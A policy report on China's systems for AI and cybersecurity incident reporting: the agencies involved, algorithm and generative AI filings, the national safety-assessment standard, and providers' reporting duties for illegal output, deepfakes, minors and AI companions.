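# How China Collects Reports of AI and Cybersecurity Incidents, and What It Could Share Abroad

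## Who collects reports in China, and what they count as an incident

China has no single authority that takes reports of AI systems going wrong. People in the field use "AI incident" for an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse caused harm or nearly did, but Chinese law has no single equivalent definition. Officials learn about such events through several separate channels, built at different times for registering online services, defending computer networks, fixing software flaws and policing online content. A company with one chatbot may have to report to the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the police, and some of the chatbot's failures may fall under none of the rules. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

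### The agencies

*Cyberspace Governance in China* (Lee, 2022) calls the bodies that govern the Chinese internet a "noodle bowl". The central one is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which runs the filing systems for algorithms and AI services and coordinates cybersecurity incident reporting nationwide. Each province has its own cyberspace office, and most companies report incidents there first.

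The CAC is both a state regulator and a Communist Party office. The State Council, China's cabinet, describes it as one institution with "two nameplates", according to *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), an analysis by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Its party name is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a party body that Xi Jinping chairs. The China scholar Rogier Creemers noted in an interview with Kuo (*In a League of Its Own*, 2023) that the commission includes the heads of all the important party and state bodies. The CAC therefore coordinates ministries on behalf of a commission on which their own heads sit.

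The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began in 2011 as an office for managing online content, within the propaganda system, and in 2022 its director was still a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places the CAC directly under that department, but the State Council's 2018 notice, which DigiChina cites, lists it under the Party's Central Committee, and this account is better documented. Laws of 2016 and 2021 added cybersecurity, data security and personal information to its work. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. As of 2022 it published neither its budget nor the annual disclosure report that ordinary agencies must publish, so outsiders have little information about what it does with the reports it receives.

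Article 8 of the original 2016 Cybersecurity Law (*中华人民共和国网络安全法*) gives the CAC the coordinating role, while the telecommunications ministry and the police supervise within their own areas of responsibility.

The Ministry of Public Security, the national police, directly receives reports of incidents in critical information infrastructure, meaning networks the state has designated as vital in fields such as energy, finance and transport. Any company that suspects a crime must also report it to the police.

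The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecommunications, software and manufacturing. Makers of software and network products report flaws to MIIT, which has its own plan for handling data security incidents in the industries it oversees.

The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. The CAC's incident rules do not name it as a recipient of reports, and its powers to demand cooperation come from other laws, such as those on espionage. But China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported in September that its minister, Chen Yixin, had called for an "AI security supervision platform" to monitor AI risks.

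CNCERT is China's national computer emergency response team. Its full English name begins "National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team", and the World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation based in Beijing, lists it among its founders. CNCERT handles technical response and has contacts with similar teams abroad. A reorganisation in 2018 moved its parent centre from MIIT to the CAC. CNCERT cannot compel a report, but it handles many of them. The CAC's questions and answers on the incident rules, in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), list six ways to report a cybersecurity incident, including CNCERT's account on the messaging service WeChat, and a website and an e-mail address that both use CNCERT's internet domain.

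Foreign accounts of Chinese AI safety often mention two more bodies, but neither receives mandatory reports or has a legal right to collect incident data. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes technical standards and guides under the CAC's guidance. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, serves as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

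### Four kinds of information

Companies and citizens in China make four kinds of submissions, to different offices and for different purposes, and accounts of Chinese AI oversight often confuse them. Suppose a company in Hangzhou, in Zhejiang province, offers the public a chatbot that helps children with homework.

- A filing sets out what a service is, before any harm. The company gives the CAC a description of the chatbot and a safety assessment before launch.
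- An incident report sets out what happened. The company tells Zhejiang's cyberspace office that an intruder copied the personal details of 1.2 million pupils overnight.
- A vulnerability report sets out what someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. The company tells MIIT that a flaw in the chatbot's upload tool would let a stranger read pupils' conversations.
- A content report sets out illegal output that someone found. A parent tells the CAC's complaints line that the chatbot wrote obscene text for a child.

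The distinctions matter most when someone tries to draw conclusions about one kind of report from another. A long register of filed chatbots is not evidence that the CAC knows how often they fail, because the filings come before any failures. A flaw in the upload tool is a matter for MIIT as long as nobody has exploited it. Once an intruder does, the company may also have to send the CAC an incident report, and the reports to the two agencies may describe the same few lines of code.

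Content reports come from providers and the public. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to report illegal content they discover. The public can complain to the CAC's reporting centre, which opened a section for AI complaints in June 2026. Xinhua's *中央网信办举报中心开设“涉AI应用乱象举报专区”* (2026) lists the 14 kinds of problem the section accepts. Seven concern content, including false information, impersonation and harm to minors. The other seven concern the service itself, including failure to file a model, poisoned training data and lax safety management of open-source models. The public can therefore report some safety and security defects through the content hotline, 12377, although cybersecurity incidents have a separate hotline, 12387.

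### What counts as an incident

The broadest definition in force comes from the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures (the Incident Reporting Measures), which the CAC issued in September 2025. According to the CAC's explanation, a cybersecurity incident is an event that harms a network or information system, or its data and business applications, and negatively affects the state, society or the economy. The cause may be an attack, human action, a hidden vulnerability, a hardware or software defect or breakdown, or a force outside anyone's control.

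Because the definition includes defects, an AI system can cause an incident without an attacker. But there must be harm to a system, its data or its applications. The definition fits poorly if the homework chatbot runs exactly as built and persuades a child to do something dangerous, because no network or data has been harmed.

The CAC also grades incidents by size as ordinary, relatively large, major or particularly major, and requires reports of those that are relatively large or above. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives the example of a relatively large incident that affects the personal information of more than one million citizens. The duty to report applies to network operators, a term that covers anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, including foreign companies operating in China. Incidents involving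 state secrets follow separate guidelines, according to CBL Translations' full translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

MIIT's definition covers only data, but it counts more kinds of harm than the CAC's. Its trial emergency plan, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, defines a data security incident as one in which someone alters, destroys, leaks, or illegally obtains or uses data, harming national security, the public interest or the lawful rights of individuals or organisations. Harm to one company's rights can therefore be enough, whereas the CAC's definition requires an effect on the state, society or the economy. Some incidents can meet both definitions. Conventus Law's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures In China* (2025) notes that three separate laws already require reporting, one for cybersecurity incidents, one for data security incidents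 and one for breaches of personal information. The theft from the chatbot company could fall under all three.

China's closest thing to an official definition of an AI incident is in a non-binding emergency-response guide for generative AI services, which TC260 issued in September 2025. The guide has ten categories of incident, including content breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, and ranks severity by the importance of the service and its data, business losses and harm to society, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) traces the categories to GB/T 20986-2023, the general cybersecurity standard on which the CAC also based its four grades. TC260 has thus applied a classification made for computer networks to AI, and it counts objectionable text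 as a type of incident alongside stolen data.

### Which documents bind

Whether a company must report an incident depends on the legal rank of the document that calls for the report. China Daily's English text of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out how legal documents rank below the constitution.

The national legislature or its standing committee passes laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, which rank highest of the three types of rules described here. The State Council makes administrative regulations, which rank second, such as the *网络数据安全管理条例* on network data security. Ministries and similar bodies issue departmental rules, which rank third and are often called "measures" or "provisions". All three types bind companies. Departmental rules from different ministries have equal authority, and the State Council decides when they conflict.

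Article 91 of the Legislation Law bars departments from using the lowest of the three to add to anyone's obligations without a basis in a higher instrument. This helps explain why Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) says that the Incident Reporting Measures create no new substantive obligations. The laws already required reporting, and the CAC added the thresholds, recipients and deadlines needed to apply that requirement.

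The CAC's place in this order was once uncertain. In 2022 DigiChina questioned whether the CAC's rules were departmental rules, because the State Council did not count the CAC as part of its own system. The Legislation Law, as amended in 2023, extends rulemaking to "bodies prescribed by law", which appears broad enough to cover the CAC. In any case, the DiDi fine suggests that companies have good reason to treat the CAC's measures as binding.

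Most national standards in this field are marked GB/T, for "recommended", but they can carry more force than that label suggests. FIIA's *China's approach to AI standardisation* (2024) explains that a standard can become compulsory if a law or regulation incorporates it. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* adds that regulators often use recommended standards to judge compliance with binding law. The clearest case is TC260's standard for generative AI services. It is formally a recommendation, but China Media Project reports that a model must meet the CAC's standards to complete the filing required for a legal launch. Enforcement after launch is less certain. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the final text, questions how enforceable the standard's stricter requirements are while Chinese companies compete to release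 models quickly.

Practice guides rank lower still. TC260's secretariat drafts them to explain laws and standards, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes them as practical guidance "rather than binding regulation". The emergency-response guide is one of them, so its instruction to report serious incidents immediately does not by itself bind providers. However, a provider that ignored it might struggle to show that it had met its duties under the binding rules. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework (the Framework), now in its third version, is more general than the practice guides. It sets out risks and recommended responses but creates no legal obligations.

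### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking engineers usually separate. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao 2026), a proposal to reform Chinese technical vocabulary, borrows a test from the researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby to tell them apart. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security the harm its surroundings may do to the system. A car that misreads a junction has a safety problem, while a car whose software a thief has altered has a security problem, which may then cause a crash.

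Forms, standards and review checklists have no easy way to record the difference between safety and security, which are both called *anquan* in Chinese. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, does not claim that Chinese engineers are unaware of this difference. But reviewers who read that a self-driving car has an *anquan* problem may check the list of driving hazards and never consider how an attacker could tamper with a software update. An incident form has the same weakness if it records only the type of *anquan* event.

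Foreign readers can't see the problem in translation. On the cover page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the same two characters, 安全, appear in English as "Safety" in the title and as the "security" in "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name.

In Chinese policy, *anquan* covers more than either "safety" or "security" does in English. TMTPost's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reproduces a list of five *anquan* risks in AI that a CAC official, Wang Lihong, gave at a press conference on 1 September 2026: unreliable output, extreme loss of control, fast-changing applications, deliberate misuse and "technological hegemony" in global AI. That month, the Minister of State Security also included political rumours, automated hacking and data leaks under *anquan*. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*,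 a translation of a draft standard on training data, notes that the draft uses *anquan* to cover people's physical safety, disinformation and the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, has argued that the vague term *anquan* has begun to include international worries about existential risk. China Media Project argues that political control still comes first. It points to the 2025 standard for generative AI services, which names 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The 2026 documents support Sheehan on scope, because the Framework's preface warns of AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. But China Media Project has the stronger case on enforcement. Content control is part of the filing process and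 of providers' binding duties, while loss of control over AI appears mainly in guidance. A Chinese count of AI *anquan* incidents could therefore consist largely of forbidden text, and foreign readers would need to know which categories it includes before comparing it with their own countries' figures.

The main channels differ as follows.

| Channel | Receiving body | Trigger | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
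| Algorithm filing | CAC | Offering certain types of algorithm to the public | Yes |
| Generative AI filing | CAC, through provincial offices | Launching a generative AI service for the public in China | Yes |
| Cybersecurity incident report | Usually the provincial cyberspace office; for critical infrastructure, the sector's protection department and the police | An incident graded "relatively large" or higher | Yes |
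| Data security incident report in MIIT's industries | MIIT and its local counterparts | Harmful alteration, destruction, leak, theft or misuse of data | Yes, through the Data Security Law |
| Vulnerability report | MIIT | A maker learns of a flaw in its own product | Yes |
| Provider's content report | The competent authority, often the CAC | The provider finds illegal output | Yes |
| Public complaint about AI | CAC's reporting centre | Anyone notices one of 14 kinds of problem | No, voluntary |
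| Report under TC260's emergency-response guide | The competent authority | A serious incident in a generative AI service | No, guidance only |

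## The algorithm and generative AI filing systems

The CAC first learns of most AI services through a filing, or *bei'an* (备案). In Chinese administrative practice, the word usually means a notification, in which a company submits a record and the authority keeps it. A licence is stricter because the company has to wait for permission. The algorithm filing is close to a notification, but the generative AI filing works more like a licence despite sharing the name. A company that trains its own public chatbot normally has to complete both.

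### Three regulations

The CAC and three other agencies created the algorithm filing system through their provisions on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 24 requires certain providers to file. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), by the law firm Han Kun, lists the five types of algorithm the provisions cover: those that generate or synthesise content, push personalised content, rank and select items, search and filter, or dispatch and make decisions (for example, assigning delivery orders to riders).

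The deep synthesis provisions, issued jointly by the CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, followed on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is Chinese regulators' term for using deep learning and similar methods to produce text, voices, images, video or virtual people. The provisions extended the filing duty to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. A firm that sells voice cloning to app makers may therefore have to file even if the public has never heard of it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) says the algorithm registry created by these two regulations became a cornerstone of Chinese AI governance.

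The interim measures on generative AI have applied since 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of certain generative services to carry out a safety assessment and complete the algorithm filing under the 2022 provisions. The CAC has in practice developed a separate filing for the model, which its notices base on the interim measures, although Article 17 does not describe it. As a result, the requirements that decide whether a chatbot may launch are mostly in application forms, provincial guidance and a TC260 standard rather than in the regulation itself.

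### Who has to file

The trigger in all three regulations is that a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The CAC and the police had already defined the phrase in a 2018 regulation on safety assessments. The definition covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, livestreaming, and any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could move people to take a particular action.

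The filing test is based on influence over the public, not technical power or physical danger. A simple recommendation algorithm on a news app easily meets it, but software that controls a chemical plant does not, however much harm it could do, because it is not a channel for public opinion. Chatbots are less obviously covered because they talk to one person at a time, but a chatbot can discuss politics with millions of people. Companies generally assume that a chatbot open to the public has to be filed.

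The interim measures also exclude some uses altogether. Article 2 exempts companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Three groups fall outside as a result:

- Internal use. A bank that runs a model only for its own staff need not file it.
- Research. A university or AI company can train and test a model without filing it, as long as the public has no access.
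- Purely overseas services. A Chinese company that offers its chatbot only to users abroad owes the CAC no generative AI filing for it.

Because of the exemption, the filing system gives the CAC no information about models that have not been released. An AI company usually has its strongest model in-house for some time before release, and if the model is never released, the company never files it. Officials may still know of such models through other contacts with the companies.

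The filing duty applies to foreign and Chinese companies alike. In July 2026 the CAC published the filings of seven generative AI services that run on mobile phones, including Apple Intelligence, according to Xinhua's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

### What goes into the algorithm filing

A provider has ten working days from the start of its service to file the algorithm, so the service can legally be running before the CAC learns of it. The CAC then has 30 working days to check that the papers are complete and either issue a number and publish the filing or explain why it will not.

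The company first gives its name and registration details, names a person responsible for algorithm safety, and describes its internal arrangements, including how it would respond to an algorithm safety incident. It then describes the type of algorithm, the form and field of the service, where the data comes from and whether it includes biometric or identity information, the model, and how staff can intervene in the results. A self-assessment report covers the risks the company foresees and its safeguards against them, such as monitoring, data protection and content controls. Finally, the company drafts a short description for publication.

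| Information | Public | CAC |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, product and algorithm name | Yes | Yes |
| Type of algorithm or provider's role, main purpose, filing number | Yes | Yes |
| Short description of how the algorithm works and what it is for | Yes, in the provider's words | Yes |
| Responsible person and contact details | No | Yes |
| Data sources and use of biometric or identity data | No | Yes |
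| Self-assessment report and safeguards | No | Yes |
| Internal procedure for handling incidents | No | Yes |

Outsiders learned about the unpublished part of the form largely from its instruction manual, which the CAC had put online for companies. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) used the manual to show that companies had to disclose more than the public entries contained, including information on training data and a safety self-assessment. The registry was then months old, and the CAC had published its first list in August 2022, covering 30 algorithms from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The study is still useful for understanding the form's design, but it predates ChatGPT's Chinese rivals, the deep synthesis filings and the generative AI procedure. The manual also cannot show how carefully companies fill in the form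 or what officials do with the answers.

On 9 November 2026 the CAC closed the system that Sheehan and Du described and opened a single portal for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain filings, as it announced in *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). Anyone can search the new portal by company, filing name or filing number, according to the technology site IT Home. The single portal should make it easier for the CAC to see all of a company's filings together. The announcement did not change what the three regulations require of companies.

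A provider that refuses to correct a failure to file its algorithm, or whose case is serious, faces a small fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly US$1,400 to US$14,000) and an order to stop updating its content. The order would harm a large platform far more than the fine.

### How a generative AI service gets its number

Suppose the Hangzhou company has trained its own model for the homework chatbot. Before launch, it applies to Zhejiang's cyberspace office with an application form, a safety assessment report, the terms of service, the rules its staff followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office checks the documents, tests the model and passes the case to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews it again. If the CAC is satisfied, it issues a filing number, and the company can open the chatbot to the public.

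In February 2026 Beijing's city government announced that it had cut the average filing time to two months, partly by giving companies one-to-one guidance. It also said that 216 large models had completed the filing there, more than anywhere else in the country (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

The interim measures formally require only a filing, but for a public chatbot the process works as a licence. The company has to wait for a filing number, and officials test the product and can send the application back until the answers satisfy them. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, investigated whether the system is a registration or a licence, using official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers who had taken companies through the process. ChinaTalk points out that a register would be a light form of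 oversight, while a licence would let the government decide which models go online and could later serve to control more dangerous ones.

### The safety assessment

The assessment follows GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since 1 November 2025 that began as a TC260 technical guide (TC260-003) in February 2024. The assessment covers the training data and the model's answers and refusals.

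All the tests depend on the standard's 31 risks, which fall into five groups:

- Eight concern "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion of state power, promoting terrorism or spreading false information.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health.
- Five concern commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property or revealing trade secrets.
- Seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy, reputation, and physical and mental health.
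- Two concern inaccurate or unreliable output in services where accuracy matters especially, such as medical advice.

The company first checks a sample from each data source before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful, the company must not use that source. It then checks the collected data twice, once by hand and once with keywords and automatic classifiers.

To test the model, the company builds three banks of questions. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the eight political risks and at least 20 for each of the other 23 risks. The second has at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups. Without the third bank, a developer could pass by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive.

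| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

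Companies also need a keyword library for filtering, which the 2024 version set at a minimum of 10,000 terms.

The standard tolerates a fairly high error rate for a strict censorship regime. A model can pass even if it gives unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and answers 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. The CAC's own testing may be harsher, and companies have good reason to aim well above the minimum.

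Small samples are also likely to miss rare faults. If a model goes badly wrong in one answer out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of finding an example. A chatbot with the same failure rate that gives a million answers a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. Tests before launch have this weakness in any industry, which is one reason regulators elsewhere also collect reports of problems that occur after launch.

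The danger that the homework chatbot persuades a child to do something harmful falls under physical and mental health, which is one of the 31 risks. The company could meet the minimum for that risk with 20 questions covering every kind of user and injury, while it would need at least 400 on the political group. It could distribute another 1,140 questions as it likes to reach 2,000, so a careful developer could test child safety thoroughly, but the standard does not require this.

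None of the 31 risks is what researchers on advanced AI call a dangerous capability, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack without help or to evade human control. The 2024 version told providers to pay attention to systems that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to misuse for malicious software and for biological or chemical weapons. But it included no question bank, sample or pass mark for any of these. A new version of a model could therefore be much better at hacking than the previous one without any change to the figures in the table.

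### Apps built on someone else's model

Most companies that offer an AI feature have not trained a model. If the Hangzhou company instead sends pupils' questions to a large developer's filed model, it can use a lighter procedure called registration (*dengji*, 登记). In *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the CAC describes registration as the route for apps and features that directly call a filed model's capabilities through a programming interface or by other means. The local cyberspace office handles registration without a central review.

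The reasoning is that the developer has already tested the model. This holds for the training data, but less well for the product. An app maker writes the instructions that shape the chatbot's character, chooses what documents it can search and decides who may use it. A general model that passed tests designed for adult users may behave differently as a cheerful tutor for nine-year-olds. Provincial offices can also ask for a safety assessment of the app, and their requirements vary. A company that retrains the model on its own data, rather than just calling it, will probably need a full filing.

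Registration records which products depend on which model, information that the algorithm filing alone does not reliably provide. The CAC also requires apps and features already online to display the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. A parent, researcher or foreign regulator can therefore find out which company's model the homework chatbot uses.

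### How many services have filed

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing, and 955 apps and features had completed registration. For earlier years, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the number added that year.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
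| Generative AI services filed | 302 | 748 | 1,245 |
| Apps and features registered | 105 | 435 | 955 |

Registrations have started to grow faster than filings, which involve more scrutiny. Companies completed 520 registrations and 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, including 224 registrations and 133 filings in September and October.

The algorithm filings are harder to count because the CAC publishes them in separate lists. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* traces the deep synthesis lists from June 2023 to the nineteenth list on 30 October 2026. Adding these filings to the generative AI figures would count many products twice, since one chatbot can appear in both systems.

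China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) cites an official report that counted 10,740 companies in large models, AI agents, robotics and related fields, and more than 700 million people using generative AI in China by June 2026. The 2,200 filed and registered services equal about a fifth of the number of companies. This does not show that four-fifths of the companies are breaking the rules, because many of them make robots or industrial software and have nothing to file.

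Enforcement figures give a better hint of how many AI products the registers cover. In July 2026 the CAC announced that it had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules in the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly AI bulletin. That is over six times as many as the two registers held three months later. Some of these products may have had a filing and broken other rules, and the CAC may have counted very small tools as products. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with a register that includes most of the AI products people in China can find. The registers almost certainly include the big chatbots, but they probably leave out the many small face-swapping tools, companion apps and simple copies of other services.

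### What companies must update

A provider has 10 working days to amend an algorithm filing when the filed information changes, and 20 working days to cancel it after closing the service. The interim measures apply the same procedures to generative AI.

Whether a provider needs to file a change depends on whether the change affects something in the filing. For example, Apple Intelligence completed a filing for tablets and laptops on 9 November 2026, four months after the publication of its phone service, according to a headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). It is less clear whether a new version of the underlying model needs to be filed. Under TC260's standard, the provider should repeat the safety assessment after an important update, but it organises the assessment itself and decides which updates are important.

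The CAC's figures suggest that few changes reach the published register. Its notice for September and October reported a change to one generative AI filing, when more than 1,100 services had filings. Chinese developers revise their models far more often than that. Companies may be sending provinces updates that the CAC does not announce, but a chatbot's public entry may still not describe the model it now runs on.

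The 2018 regulation on safety assessments comes closer to tracking failure. A provider must carry out a new assessment when its user numbers rise significantly, when new technology changes the service in a major way, or when the spread of illegal or harmful information shows that its safeguards are not working. It submits the report to the local cyberspace office and the police. The last condition makes a past failure grounds for a new report, but it covers only failures of content control, and the report need not contain a full account of what went wrong.

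Neither filing has a dedicated section for past incidents, dangerous capabilities, or models that the company has trained but not released. The algorithm filing comes closest to covering incidents because it describes the company's emergency procedure, but the company does not have to disclose how often it has used the procedure. The regulations allow the CAC to request "other" information, and the interim measures require providers to explain their training data and algorithms during an inspection. Officials could therefore ask about all of these things, but a company does not have to volunteer them in the filing.

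### How useful the filings are when something goes wrong

The filings are useful for responding to incidents as well as for censorship. Suppose researchers discover that a popular Chinese model can be tricked into revealing other users' conversations. The CAC already knows who developed the model and has the name of a responsible person. It can check the registrations of hundreds of apps to see which ones call the model, and it knows each company's province, and so which local office should phone. Many governments would have to start by searching app stores and writing to general enquiry addresses. The developer also submitted its test questions and results to the CAC, so officials could run the same questions again and compare the results.

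The filing systems also give the CAC leverage, because a company that needs a filing number to stay online has a strong reason to answer when the CAC calls. The CAC can cancel an algorithm filing obtained with false information.

But the company supplied nearly everything in the file while it was seeking approval. The self-assessment describes the risks it was willing to write down. The test results show how the model answered questions that the company had largely chosen, with a heavy emphasis on forbidden content. Three years later, the chatbot may have a new model, ten times as many users and a record of serious mistakes, and the file may contain none of this. For services that run on a phone, even the provider may have few records of what its model told people, because some of the processing happens on the phone.

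The filings are most useful for identification. In the first hours of an emergency, officials can use them to find out who runs a well-known public service, what it is for and whom to call. The filings are much weaker as evidence of safety, because a filing number shows only that a company met a required standard on a particular set of tests before launch, mostly tests of the model's outputs. There is also little public evidence that officials use the filings in emergencies. The CAC publishes how many services have filed, but not how often it has consulted a filing after an accident or whether the contact details were still correct. It relies on providers to meet separate reporting duties for information about what happens after launch.

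## What AI providers must report after something goes wrong

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a company that runs a public chatbot to tell the authorities when it discovers that its model has produced illegal output or that someone has used the chatbot to break the law. Other rules add duties concerning particular products and children. TC260's emergency-response guide gives the most detailed instructions for handling an AI incident, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

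### The duty in the generative AI measures

Article 14 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's English text, requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it and remove it. The provider must also correct the fault, for example through "model optimization training", and "report to the relevant departments in charge". Providers must correct the model because it may generate the same content again, whereas a social media platform can usually deal with an illegal post by deleting it.

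The second duty is to act when users misuse the service. If someone uses the Hangzhou company's homework chatbot to write scam messages to parents, the company must warn the user, limit functions, or suspend or end the user's service, in line with the law and its user agreement. It must also keep the relevant records and report to the authorities.

The article leaves out most of what a company would need to know to write a report:

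- It sets no deadline. The word "promptly" applies to dealing with the content, and the measures give no number of hours or days for the report.
- It prescribes no form. A company does not have to state the model version, the number of people affected or the cause.
- It has no severity scale. One obscene sentence and a flood of instructions for making explosives create the same duty.
- It names no recipient. Article 16 gives eight kinds of department a part in supervising generative AI, from the internet regulator to the education authorities.

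Read literally, Article 14 would require a large chatbot company to report every illegal answer it finds, possibly hundreds a day. Companies almost certainly don't do this, and the CAC does not appear to publish how many Article 14 reports it receives. The duty is probably more useful as a general obligation that officials can invoke after a scandal than as a steady source of data.

A deadline would also have drawbacks. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. But the slides also define incident reporting as a formal notice that a company sends to a designated authority within a set period, and Article 14 specifies neither an authority nor a period.

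Companies also have reasons not to report. Article 9 makes a provider responsible for its chatbot's output as the producer of that content, so a company that reports illegal output may be giving officials evidence against itself. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service. The measures contain no provision for leniency in return for self-reporting, although China's general law on administrative penalties provides for lighter treatment when an offender admits a violation that officials did not know about.

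Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that this conflict is common in other industries. They reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical fields in the United States and concluded that one system can rarely be used for both punishment and learning, because people who fear a fine hold back information. In American aviation, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a voluntary and confidential reporting system to address this problem. Under Article 14, by contrast, providers report to departments that can punish them.

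### Two companies, one bad answer

The measures' definition of a provider includes companies that offer generative AI through a programming interface. If the homework chatbot runs on a large developer's model, both companies may therefore be providers, and Article 14 does not specify which of them should report a bad answer. The app maker sees the conversation and the developer can correct the model, so each could reasonably expect the other to report the answer.

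The Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau says that a company calling someone else's filed model is itself a service provider and must complete its own registration and safety assessment. The bureau also described filing as an entry procedure, not proof of safety. It published these findings on 6 December, after the ministry had local police inspect AI models and services that had completed filing or registration in 2026. National Business Daily's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026) reproduces the findings.

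The inspectors also found that most operators concentrated on reducing wrong output from their models and had little verifiable control over what happened to the output and data afterwards. A company that cannot trace an answer or a data source will struggle to explain an incident in a report, even if it wants to. The bureau told companies to keep records along the data's whole path. It also warned that a written policy may count against a company that cannot show it followed the policy.

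### Duties for deepfakes, children and companions

Under the deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, a provider that finds people using its service to make or spread false information must similarly take steps to refute it, keep records and report to the CAC and other authorities. For example, a voice-cloning company that discovers a fake recording of an earthquake warning would have to delete the file and help tell the public it is fake.

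Children have stronger protection because the State Council's regulations on protecting minors online rank above the CAC's measures. They took effect on 1 January 2024 and apply to online services in general. A provider that finds users posting prohibited material, including content that lures children into self-harm or suicide, must stop its spread, keep records and report to the CAC, the police and other departments. This duty fits user posts better than a chatbot's own answers. A second duty applies more clearly to the homework company. If children's personal information leaks or may have leaked, the company must start its emergency plan at once, report promptly to the CAC and other authorities, and inform the affected children and their guardians.

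The newest binding rules cover AI companions. Five agencies issued interim measures on human-like interactive services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), the measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. This definition clearly includes a virtual girlfriend but probably not a homework chatbot, unless the company also markets it as a companion. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly users among the main requirements.

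An emergency involving an AI companion may be a crisis for a single user. The CAC's December 2025 draft proposed that when a user clearly expressed an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, a staff member should take over the conversation and the company should contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This could save a life, but because the alert goes to the user's contacts, regulators would not learn from it how often such crises occur.

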